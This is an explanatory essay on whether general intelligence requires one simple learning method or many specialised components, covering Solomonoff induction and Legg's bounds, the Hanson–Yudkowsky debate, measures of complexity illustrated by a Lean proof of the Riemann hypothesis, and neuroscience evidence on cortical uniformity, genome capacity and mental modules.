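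The 2026 result improves on the older bound by counting only the information in the rival's program that is about the data and that the learner didn't already have. Suppose the data are the results of a thousand evenly matched tennis games. A rival whose program contains all the results loses nothing, while Solomonoff induction loses about a thousand bits, because the rival had that much of the answer in advance. If the rival's program contained a billion irrelevant coin tosses instead, the older bound would allow it an advantage of a billion bits, and the new one almost none.

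Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program can't be expected to create much new information about the data, even if it uses random numbers. A rival can therefore do much better than Solomonoff induction only if its program already contains part of the answer. Solomonoff induction may still predict poorly, since the data could be unpredictable, but no realistic alternative would do much better.

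The bound depends on the predictor being able to hedge by giving probabilities. If it must guess 0 or 1 and is scored by its number of mistakes, there is a sequence on which Solomonoff induction is wrong every time. At least one of the rules "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" would be right at least half the time on that sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, because no computer could generate it.

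No computer can run Solomonoff induction either. To count the votes, a computer would have to determine which programs will print another symbol. A program that has printed nothing for a year may be about to print a symbol, or it may be stuck in a loop, and Turing proved in the 1930s that there is no general method for determining which. A computer can keep revising its estimate of the vote by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close the estimate is.

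### Why no short program can learn everything

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, examined whether a predictor that computers can run could be both very general and very short. He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate must itself be about n bits long or more. This is true even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and only has to stop making mistakes eventually.

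For any given predictor, the proof shows how to build a sequence that defeats it. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the symbols before it. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and after that always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The sequence then starts with 1. The predictor next guesses 1, so the second symbol is 0. Continuing this way produces the very simple sequence 101010…, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

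A program can print the contradicting sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. If a predictor succeeds on every sequence with complexity up to n bits, it can't be much shorter than n bits.

A ten-kilobyte learner will be wrong at every step on some sequence whose description is only slightly longer than ten kilobytes. Making the learner guess at random doesn't solve the problem, because the sequence can always continue with whichever symbol the learner is less likely to guess, and then the learner does no better than chance. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to set out a formal logic of induction. Putnam had seen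 that no computable method can pick up every computable pattern.

This also shows why searching through all programs, shortest first, doesn't give a universal predictor. The program that fits the symbols so far may never print the next one, so the learner needs a rule for when to stop running it. Any computable rule will stop too early on some sequences.

Legg also described predictors that come close to his limit. A predictor of about 80,034 bits, plus a fixed overhead, can learn every endless sequence that a program of up to 80,000 bits can print. Nearly all of the predictor's bits store the number of programs up to that length that print an endless sequence. The predictor runs all programs up to that length side by side until that many have printed far enough, and it can then safely stop waiting for the others.

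I think this detail matters because the extra complexity the theorem requires is nothing like the complexity the many-tools view describes.

It isn't a set of tools for different subjects, and a built-in part for recognising faces or parsing sentences wouldn't supply the missing number.

Legg also proved that mathematicians can't find very general predictors by proof. Suppose they could prove that a particular program learns every sequence of up to n bits. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and print the predictor the proof was about. The predictor would therefore have a very short description, which contradicts the theorem once n is large enough. For reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, Legg put the limit at around n = 1,000. Beyond that, people would have to develop such predictors by experiment.

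### What a short program can still learn

A simple learner can learn some very complex sequences. If a coin is tossed a million times and the results are repeated forever, the sequence has a description length of about a million bits. A very short program can still learn it by looking for the shortest repeating block that fits everything so far. It gets about half of the first million symbols wrong and hardly any after that. The same program can learn any other repeating block, however long. Legg's proof uses a simpler case: a predictor that always guesses 0 and a sequence that starts with a long random stretch followed only by zeros.

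One short predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate reasonably fast. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It picks the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the symbols so far, and predicts that program's next symbol. Legg showed that the predictor eventually gets every symbol right if some program generates the sequence and takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth symbol, for all large enough n. By the 300th symbol, this limit is about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute.

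So no short program that a computer can run is universal, but one may be enough to learn the regularities in our world. If the processes behind what people see and hear are computable, they presumably don't take 10⁹⁰ steps to produce the next event. A child or an AI system is unlikely to encounter the sequences in Legg's theorem, and general intelligence doesn't require learning them, so the theorem gives little support to the many-tools view.

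The short predictor eventually stops making mistakes, but that could be long after anyone needs its predictions. By the hundredth symbol, it may already need about 10⁶⁰ steps to make a single guess. The result therefore does not settle the question in favour of the simple-learner view. Legg remarked that limiting how long the sequences take to generate makes the problem trivial if the predictor still has unlimited resources. He thought a more useful theory would also limit the predictor's resources and ask how quickly it learns, which is much harder to analyse.

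### Simple in which language?

Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight, and how short a program is depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for a trillion symbols but can matter a great deal for a small problem. The table for a rule on 19 numbers takes only 81 bits, while a translator between two programming languages may take thousands. Someone could design a language in which x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is a single short command and "leave the number as it is" needs a long program. A learner that gave more weight to short programs in that language would turn 0 into 9.

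Sterkenburg thinks this makes it nearly meaningless to describe an AI system as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. He points out that for any prediction method a computer can run, one can choose a language and a limit on computing time that make it count as an approximation.

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by dropping the idea of a single absolute standard of simplicity. They measure how accessible something is from an "information vantage point", meaning all the information a learner can already use. Someone who knows *Hamlet* by heart needs only the words "Text of *Hamlet*" to specify the play, but for a reader with no access to a library, the shortest specification may be a compressed copy of the text. Similarly, a learner that already has several programming languages available can select whichever suits the problem with a short instruction, so the choice of the original language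 matters much less.

This is a reasonable way to decide which predictor is best for somebody in a given position, but it changes what counts as short. A short command can download an enormous library of software, and a learner that depends on that library isn't simple in the sense that matters to Hanson and Yudkowsky. Applying the 2026 bound to their dispute requires counting everything the learner starts with. For a newborn, that means everything it inherits, including whatever the genome supplies.

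Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for simplicity explains why Solomonoff induction works. It is guaranteed to succeed eventually because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large collection, and many other ways of assigning the weights would give the same guarantee. Any version that a computer can run loses the guarantee. He concludes that advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather have researchers work out what bias a learning method has and which situations it suits.

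He is right that simplicity isn't needed for eventual success, but the starting weights affect how many mistakes a learner makes on the way. The bound on the extra log loss is about 10 bits if the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a thousand, and 80,000 bits if it starts with a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰. A preference for simple programs is therefore valuable if the processes in our world tend to have short descriptions in the learner's language, which is an empirical question.

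Some evidence suggests that neural networks have roughly the right bias, toward simple functions, before they learn anything. Sterkenburg describes a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who set a network's weights at random and looked at which functions it computed. Simple functions, as measured by a standard compression method, were exponentially more likely than complicated ones. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that random weights in a wide network are disproportionately likely to produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute.

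Nobody had to write this preference into the networks as a long list, which is encouraging for the simple-learner view. However, a small network isn't quite the same as a short program, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the preference extends to short programs in general. Sterkenburg finds the 2025 result interesting but considers it only a starting point, because researchers still have to find out which kinds of data the bias suits.

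### The cost of searching

The bounds for Solomonoff induction also ignore computing time. One way to approximate Solomonoff induction is to run all programs at once, giving each n-bit program a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the time. A 100-bit program would then get one step in every 2¹⁰⁰, or about one every 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. Each additional bit doubles the wait, and a ten-kilobyte program has 800 times as many bits.

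With unlimited computing time, a learner could do without much human ingenuity. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that someone in 1960, or perhaps even Plato, could then have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by searching for good predictors. They leave open how much of that design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language. In practice, researchers took decades to find it, and a learner that starts with a suitable design does not have to repeat the search.

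Turing gave an example of how hard such a search can be. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to a sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. The program was short and ran quickly, so Solomonoff induction would soon have learned to predict its replies, but a learner with a realistic amount of time might never do so.

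Built-in knowledge can make such a problem easy. Suppose a learner started with a copy of Turing's program that was complete except for one unknown 20-bit setting. Even at two seconds per attempt, it could try all of the roughly one million possibilities in 25 days. The strongest argument the mathematics allows for the many-tools view is that specific parts might be necessary because a short learner would take too long without them, even if it could eventually learn the same things. This argument is weaker for regularities that are easy to find, such as a repeating block, because building in the answer helps the learner very little.

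## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

In October 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of the debate. According to MIRI, he stressed that the program used one neural network instead of its predecessor's two, and that it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better. Hanson replied that the best evidence of how much complexity a strong, broad system needs is the complexity we observe in such systems. The human brain is arguably one, and strong, broad AI systems will be others once they exist. He suggested that, until then, people could study how complexity is distributed across the strongest and broadest systems available.

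By that standard, one capable program built mainly on one simple tool shows little. Hanson already expected people to find more simple, general tools, so AlphaGo Zero only raised the number of known tools from N to N + 1. An analogy in the discussion under his post was terrorism, where a large attack is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every quiet day is evidence that they are not, and only the whole record shows a trend. One commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero had also made other parts unnecessary, since earlier Go programs relied on complicated combinations of knowledge about the game.

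Another commenter asked what would convince Hanson, or anyone who agreed with him, that one AI system could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Someone who leaned towards Hanson's view named two findings: a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data showing AI systems gaining ability without gaining complexity. Someone replied that this was a reasonable statement of the most relevant kind of evidence.

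The person who proposed these findings also described the expected long-run trend. Engineers would try variations on a design until somebody found a way for the system to learn what they had been adjusting. They would then vary the new, simpler design until the same thing happened again. Without such repeated simplifications, ability would have to grow as it does in ordinary software, by adding subsystems and covering more special cases.

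Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that two other things could change his mind: examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, and evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

### One theorem, two lengths

All these tests require a measure of complexity, and a recent mathematical proof shows how misleading such a measure can be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof has 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of its files. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues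 at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines and passed every check.

These counts don't include the same things. Jay (2026) explains in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the 76,000 lines are only code. Comments bring the total to about 95,000, and blank lines bring it to 113,000. The 17.4 million seems to include every line, while Sernau's own comparison starts from about 15 million, which is probably only code. The proof therefore became about 150 times shorter counting every line, or 200 times shorter counting only code. Dividing 17.4 million by 76,000 gives about 230, but that compares every line of the longer version with only the code in the shorter one.

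Neither count includes Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that people have already written in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says the original proof "depends directly only on Mathlib", and the short version uses it too. Jay puts the original at seven times the size of Mathlib, so the library has roughly 2.5 million lines. If we add all of it to both versions, the rewrite is only about eight times shorter. The proofs are unlikely to use the whole library, so this overstates what they need, but leaving Mathlib out makes the short proof look far more self-contained than it is.

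Before the rewrite appeared, volunteers tried to shrink the original by deleting everything the final theorems didn't use. Jay reports that this saved at most about 8 percent and that the trimmed version never compiled. Nearly all the parts were therefore necessary to that proof, but a different proof of the same theorems needed about half a percent as much code.

The complexity of a working system is therefore only an upper limit on the complexity its task requires. Someone who examined the original on 21 November could have concluded that 15 million lines of code were enough, but not that a proof had to be that long. The 76,000 lines are also only an upper limit. A commenter made the same point about Hanson's standard, arguing that one evolved intelligence shows how much complexity is sufficient but is very weak evidence about the minimum. The brain may be complicated because evolution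 rarely starts again from a clean design. A complicated system therefore supports the many-tools view only to the extent that a simpler one, if possible, would probably have appeared by now.

### How other measures mislead

The number of lines of code also depends on the writer's goal. Sernau's group released a readable edition of the short proof with about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition, but it proves nothing more. Line counts don't match the number of ideas either. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarises the argument in three sentences and divides it into fourteen components, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's statement that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Two people could describe this proof very differently and both be correct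 if one counted insights and the other counted lines.

Compressing a file removes repetition, so its compressed size is a better estimate of description length than its original size. But ordinary compression programs recognise only certain kinds of pattern. One that treats the digits of pi as random needs at least about 415,000 bytes to store a million of them, far more than the short program that computes them.

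True description length has the opposite fault, because it ignores the computation needed to find something. A program could check every possible Lean file, shortest first, and print the first one that proves the Riemann hypothesis. It would need only a proof checker, the relevant definitions, the statement of the hypothesis and a few lines for the search. The shortest proof therefore has a fairly short description, however long it is, but no computer could finish the search.

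Measuring size given existing libraries makes sense for an engineer who can download them free. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as the main reason for using Lean. But the measured size depends on what the library contains. Jay says that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the original proof and that the rest builds tools for it, including much established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. If others had already added those tools to Mathlib, the same proof would have counted as far smaller.

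Researchers can also remove a part of a system and see what gets worse. This shows what the system depends on now, which may not be what the job requires, as with the original Riemann proof. The test can also miss important parts. A person who loses one kidney can live normally because the other does the work, but people still need at least one. The test can exaggerate a part's role too. A computer can't do anything without a power supply, but the power supply isn't the source of its abilities.

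In a test of transfer, researchers train a system on some tasks and measure how well it does on others. Good results are impressive only if the other tasks are new to the system, which is hard to establish if it was trained on much of the internet. Both views also predict some transfer, since each of Hanson's tools serves many tasks. It also matters whether the test is of the learning method or of a trained network, because a general method can produce narrow networks. One commenter thought that AlphaGo Zero's method could learn many games, but that a network trained on one game couldn't learn a second and still play the first.

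To assess progress, Hanson prefers to look at how much of it comes from the few largest ideas. He told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of all citations, and that the best locomotives improved mostly in small steps. But citations measure attention, and researchers often stop citing an idea once everyone knows it. Hanson also said that the distribution of citations is the same in every field, including mathematics. If so, we can't use citations to tell whether intelligence resembles a field with a compact theory or one that is mostly detail, because both kinds of field would have the same distribution.

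Dividing credit among ideas is hard even with a direct measure of performance. Suppose a system scores 10, still scores 10 with either of two new ideas alone, and scores 40 with both. Whichever idea was added second will seem to have produced the whole gain. How the credit is divided is also better evidence of how suddenly AI could improve than of how long the learner's program is. A thousand small discoveries could each replace one line of a short program with a better one without making the program longer.

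### What each view predicts

The brain is the most obvious place to look because it is the one system everybody accepts as broadly competent. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two theories of it. In one, the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms, and learning mostly adjusts them and supplies them with data. In the other, a single learning algorithm produces most of the brain's abilities. The answer could be mixed. In *sciam blog article*, a message to a mailing list, Smigrodzki (2016) suggested that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a fairly uniform algorithm, while genes specify the midbrain in detail. Hanson, whose reply the message quotes, agreed that some parts may be simple.

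The table gives six observations that could favour one view, with the main confounder, or alternative explanation, for each.

| What to observe | Simple-learner view predicts | Many-tools view predicts | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| How brain areas differ before experience | One learning method in most areas, which can take over each other's work | Different methods in different areas, which can rarely trade places | Tissue that looks alike may work differently |
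| Attempts to replace hand-built software with a learned system | Success in one field after another with much the same method | Success in narrow fields, then a return to special parts | People try first where data are plentiful |
| The code that defines and trains leading AI models, over many years | Ability grows much faster than the code | Code grows roughly in step with the range of abilities | Engineers may move complications into the data or the harness |
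| Modules inside trained networks | Training produces whatever modules are useful | Important modules appear only if engineers build them in | A network may have modules that researchers can't recognise |
| Scores on many different tests | Most rise together when the learner improves | Each rises mainly when its own tools improve | More data or shared tools could raise them all |
| Tasks unlike any in training | Quick learning even where few old skills apply | Quick learning only where old tools fit | The task may resemble something in the training data |

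These are predictions of the strong versions of the two views. Someone who thinks general intelligence depends on thirty inherited mechanisms would expect results in between, and the result in any single row could not refute that position.

### How much should one observation count?

An observation favours a view only if it is more likely if that view is right than if the other is. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

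Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely, then sees a ten-year record in which AI systems gain many abilities while the code that trains them hardly grows. If this person would have given that result a probability of 60 percent on the simple-learner view and 20 percent on the many-tools view, it is three times as likely on the simple-learner view. The odds therefore move from even to 3 to 1 in favor of that view, which is a probability of 75 percent.

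Engineers may have kept the code short by putting the complications into the data. If so, the result is more likely under the many-tools view, perhaps 40 percent. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1.5, and the probability of the simple-learner view rises only to 60 percent. A record that also included the work of preparing the data could restore some of the difference between the two views' predictions.

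The same arithmetic applies to Hanson's treatment of AlphaGo Zero. He expected people to find additional simple tools whichever view was right. If the chance of such a discovery was 95 percent on Yudkowsky's view and 90 percent on Hanson's, the discovery would raise the probability of Yudkowsky's view from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. Yudkowsky would make the second number much lower, because he thought Hanson's view implied that success in any field would need many specialised components.

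Several weak observations can add up to strong evidence. One commenter counted AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth data point, since similar techniques had already worked for recognising images and playing Atari games. Four independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 5, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 84 percent. But if all four succeeded for one shared reason, such as cheaper computing power, multiplying the ratios would count much of the same evidence more than once.

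### The escape each side has

People who hold the simple-learner view can explain any failure by saying that nobody has found the right method yet. Hanson described this reply in 2019, using the phrase "mother lode" for what researchers had yet to reach. The reply may be true, but if defenders would give it after any number of failures, those failures can't count as evidence against their view.

People who hold the many-tools view can explain any success, however short the training code, by saying that the trained network's weights contain a large collection of tools. That may be true, but it describes what the network learned rather than the learning algorithm. They can also keep raising the level of complexity they say intelligence requires. A commenter complained that if the missing technique is always more complex than whatever DeepMind has just built, the word "complex" no longer means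 anything.

Each side could say beforehand what evidence would change its mind, which would make contrary results harder to explain away. Yudkowsky suggested something like this in 2017. He imagined Hanson's supporters retreating to the claim that the world contains many facts that even a very fast AI would be slow to learn, and he asked them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. Hanson's supporters could also say how short the code behind a broadly competent system would have to be before they gave up the stronger version of their view. Their opponents could say how much that code would have to grow, or how many special parts engineers would have to put back, before they stopped expecting a short method.

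## Does the human brain run on one simple learning method?

The cortex handles vision, speech, planning and much else, yet any two patches of it look rather alike under a microscope. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks this is because they learn in the same way. In 2025 he argued that the whole cortex runs a roughly uniform learning algorithm, which starts out untrained and is the main source of human intelligence. He pointed out that the design of the entire brain has to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. He also noted that, without any change to this design, people invented science, computers and rockets, which their ancestors on the African savannah never needed.

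In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its output helps the animal no more than chance would until the animal has learned something. A neural network with random weights starts the same way. Byrnes believes that the cortex, the striatum (which lies beneath the cortex and helps select actions) and the cerebellum (which helps coordinate movement) all learn from scratch. Together they make up about nine-tenths of the brain's volume. The rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, works from birth. In mice, it includes a circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away.

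A brain that learns from scratch could still be complicated. As Byrnes says, fifty thousand parts of the cortex could each start untrained and run a different learning algorithm. His argument for a simple learner therefore also needs cortical uniformity, the claim that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm.

### Is the cortex the same all over?

The idea goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In the 1950s he found that when he pushed a fine electrode straight down into a cat's cortex, the cells along its path tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. In a 1978 essay he proposed that the whole neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, consists of small columns with the same basic design. He thought that all its areas work in much the same way internally, and that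 one handles sight and another hearing because of their connections.

*The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) notes that researchers still dispute how alike cortical columns are, and that a 2005 critique argued that columns serve no specific purpose. But uniformity requires only that cortical tissue learn in much the same way everywhere, with or without columns.

Byrnes finds some evidence for this in the gradual transition between kinds of cortex. Certain parts, such as the hippocampus, have about three layers instead of six, and areas with an intermediate structure lie between the two kinds. He argues that this would be strange if the two kinds ran unrelated algorithms. Adjusting the settings of a single learning program can produce a series of useful intermediate versions, but nobody could gradually change a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles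 and have a useful program at every step.

The areas do differ, however. Byrnes accepts a 2016 map that divides the cortex into 180 areas. Jorstad et al. (2023) found several types of neuron only in the human primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. The ratio of excitatory neurons (which make other neurons more likely to fire) to inhibitory ones (which make them less likely to) was also more than twice as high there as elsewhere.

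How much these differences matter depends on whether the areas differ in their settings or in their procedures. Suppose each of the 180 areas has twenty settings of its own, such as how fast its connections change, and each setting takes ten bits. The settings would add 4.5 kilobytes to the description of the cortex, and a table of which areas connect to which would add about four more. If each area instead needed a thousand lines of its own code, the cortex would need 180,000 lines, more than the SQLite database engine contains.

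Recent counts of cell types favour the view that the brain, or at least the cortex, uses one learning method with different settings. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review of new brain atlases, compares the number of neurons in each region with the number of cell types. The number of types rises steeply with the number of neurons in the brainstem and hypothalamus, but only slightly in learning regions such as the cortex and cerebellum. The review proposes that the learning regions grow by copying a few templates, while the others grow by adding custom parts, much as business software grows by adding code for tax rules.

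The review credits Byrnes with inspiring this division of the brain, so its interpretation isn't independent support for his. The cell counts are better evidence, because researchers made the atlases for other purposes. But similar cells might still perform different computations, just as identical computer chips can run very different programs. A better test of whether two areas work alike would be to give one area the other's input.

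### Rewired ferrets and blind readers

Signals from the eyes normally reach the visual cortex through a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, while signals from the ears reach the auditory cortex through a different relay. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory relay. The auditory cortex then developed with input from the eyes.

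When the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them lines at various angles and recorded the response of the auditory cortex. Patches of cells there responded most strongly to particular angles, as in the visual cortex. The sideways connections between these cells also resembled those of the visual cortex, although nobody had operated on the auditory cortex.

In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported that ferrets could use this pathway to see. They rewired only one side of each animal's brain, then trained the ferrets to respond one way to a light and another way to a sound. When they showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets responded to it as a light. Destroying the normal visual relay on that side made little difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely stopped the ferrets from detecting the light.

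Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but deny that the auditory cortex took on a new role. They say a region has reorganised only if a new input leads it to perform a computation it could not perform before, and the animal uses the result. The ferrets needed only to detect a signal, which the auditory cortex does anyway, and nobody showed that they used the angle-sensitive cells. The 2000 study did find that the ferrets could tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than with normal vision. That task requires more than detecting a light, but it doesn't test whether the ferrets could tell angles apart.

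Sur's group had suggested that the auditory and visual cortex perform similar operations on whatever input they receive, and Makin and Krakauer reach a similar conclusion. I think this supports Byrnes's view more than it weakens it. If the auditory cortex can process signals from the eyes without changing what it computes, the two areas were probably computing similar things all along.

Blind people provide a natural version of the experiment. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues scanned the brains of blind people reading Braille and found increased activity in the visual cortex. Sighted people doing other touch tasks showed no such increase. The activity could have been a side effect, so in 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tested whether the readers needed it. They held a magnetic coil over the back of volunteers' heads to disrupt the visual cortex while the volunteers identified characters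 by touch. People who had been blind from an early age made more mistakes, but the sighted volunteers' sense of touch was unaffected. A few years later, doctors described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides, although her sense of touch seemed otherwise normal.

Makin and Krakauer think such cases usually involve strengthening connections that already exist. Brain maps can hide these connections, because researchers often label each spot by what it responds to most. Suppose a spot responds to the hand with a strength of 60 and to the face with 40. The map will show it as a hand area. If the person loses the hand, the map will show it as a face area, even though no connection has changed.

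One of their examples comes from mice, which have a separate patch of cortex for each whisker. In *Barrel cortex plasticity after photothrombotic stroke involves potentiating responses of pre-existing circuits*, researchers destroyed the patch for one whisker. Neurons in the neighbouring patches did not switch to that whisker. Some had responded to it weakly before the injury, and these responded more strongly after the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mice to rely on it.

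Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex cannot take on just any function, even early in life. Other research also suggests limits on which areas can replace each other. In 2022 Elissa Newport and colleagues studied young people who had suffered a large stroke in the left half of the brain around the time of birth. Their language was good, and it depended on areas in the right half that mirrored the usual ones on the left. If any patch of cortex could learn language equally well, it would be surprising if language always ended up in the mirror-image position. But where language develops may depend on inherited connections, and a single learning method could operate within them.

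### What a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, and the total is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A person inherits two copies, one from each parent, but they are nearly the same.

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) compares this with the information needed to list the brain's connections. He assumes 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or 100 trillion in total. Picking out one neuron from 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so the full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds. A later paper by Zador and colleagues puts the figure for the cortex alone at 10¹⁵ bits or more, which is still at least 160,000 times the genome's capacity.

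The human genome therefore can't contain a list of the brain's connections. A genome could hold such a list for a much smaller brain, such as that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A complete table of which neurons connect would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million. In people, the genome has to supply rules for growing connections, and experience or chance has to settle most of the detail.

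Byrnes uses the same limit to argue that parts of the brain must start untrained. The cerebellum has about 50 billion neurons called granule cells, which combine incoming signals in many ways. He doubts that a genome this small could determine exactly which signals reach which cell, and he notes that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a similar structure. If the mixing is random, the combination each cell will carry is unpredictable, so evolution can't set the next layer of connections in advance and the animal has to learn how to use the combinations.

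But a program far too small to list every connection can still be enormous. A genome could hold about five copies of the compressed source code of Linux, which takes up roughly 150 megabytes, or 77,500 copies of a ten-kilobyte learning program. However, the genome also has to build the liver, the skin and everything else, and much of it probably does nothing. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves about 8 percent of it, or 64 megabytes. That would be enough for two million lines of code at thirty bytes a line.

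So the figures rule out a brain whose detail is mostly inherited, but not one with thousands of inherited parts. The genome sets an upper limit on the description length of the human learner, apart from whatever the egg and the womb contribute, but that limit is too high to support either view. Genome size also isn't a good guide to mental ability, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than forty times as large as ours.

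In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and his colleagues tested how much skill a short set of rules can pass on. A large neural network represented a brain and learned a task, while a much smaller one represented a genome. Every neuron in the large network had a label made of 0s and 1s. The small network took the labels of any two neurons and calculated how strongly they should connect. The researchers trained the two networks in alternation, then used the small one to set all the weights of the large one and tested the large one without further training.

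The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network had about 600,000 weights and got 98 percent right after ordinary training. When a small network with about 2,000 weights generated the large network's weights, the large network got 94 percent right with no training of its own. Shuffling those generated weights reduced performance to chance, so its accuracy depended on the particular pattern of connections. The table shows how the results varied with the task.

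| Task | Compression | Performance before any further training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Small colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct, compared with 89% after full training |
| Two video games | Up to about 3,500-fold in one of them | Nearly as good as a trained network |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to a trained network |

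The 2,000 weights for digits would fit in four kilobytes at two bytes each. Even the 64 megabytes of preserved DNA could hold 16,000 sets that size. Recognising digits is much easier than most things animals do, and the experiment didn't count the code that defines each network. Still, the result makes the many-tools view more plausible, because it shows that an inherited skill doesn't need to take up much of a genome.

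Some of the compressed networks also kept features useful for other tasks. The researchers used the first layer of the network for photographs as the starting point for one that would learn to read house numbers. With a compressed first layer, the new network reached 50 percent accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for an uncompressed one. But compressed weights for digits did not help with pictures of clothing. A small genome may favour general features over narrow ones, but only when the original task is varied enough to require them.

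### The argument for many inherited parts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the modern theory of mental modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules are specialised and largely innate, and they work without access to most of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Fodor thought perception and language were modular, but general reasoning was not.

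Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, extended the idea of modules to reasoning. According to Kvalsund and Lepperød, they argued that evolution should favour specialised parts throughout the brain, because it can modify one without disturbing the rest. Simon's watchmaker Hora had a similar advantage. Their theory, called massive modularity, is the strong form of the many-tools view, in which the parts exist before learning starts.

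Cosmides's best-known evidence is a puzzle with four cards. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. People must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, about three-quarters correctly check the beer drinker and the underage person. Cosmides inferred that people have an inherited mechanism for detecting cheats. But people also get a lifetime of practice with permissions and rules, and Fodor himself objected that the two versions are different logical problems. The result shows that adults reason better about some rules than others, but they could have learned this difference rather than inherited it.

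Brain injuries raise the same difficulty. Zador notes that damage to a small region called the fusiform face area can permanently impair a person's ability to recognise faces. An injury elsewhere can take away speech or the understanding of it. These cases show that the adult brain has specialised parts, which both sides already accept, but not that those parts evolved for their jobs. Injuries can also leave a literate adult unable to read but still able to speak and write, and writing was invented only about five thousand years ago, too recently for a reading module to have evolved. The blind woman who lost the ability to read Braille had an equally selective loss, and Louis Braille invented his system in the 1820s.

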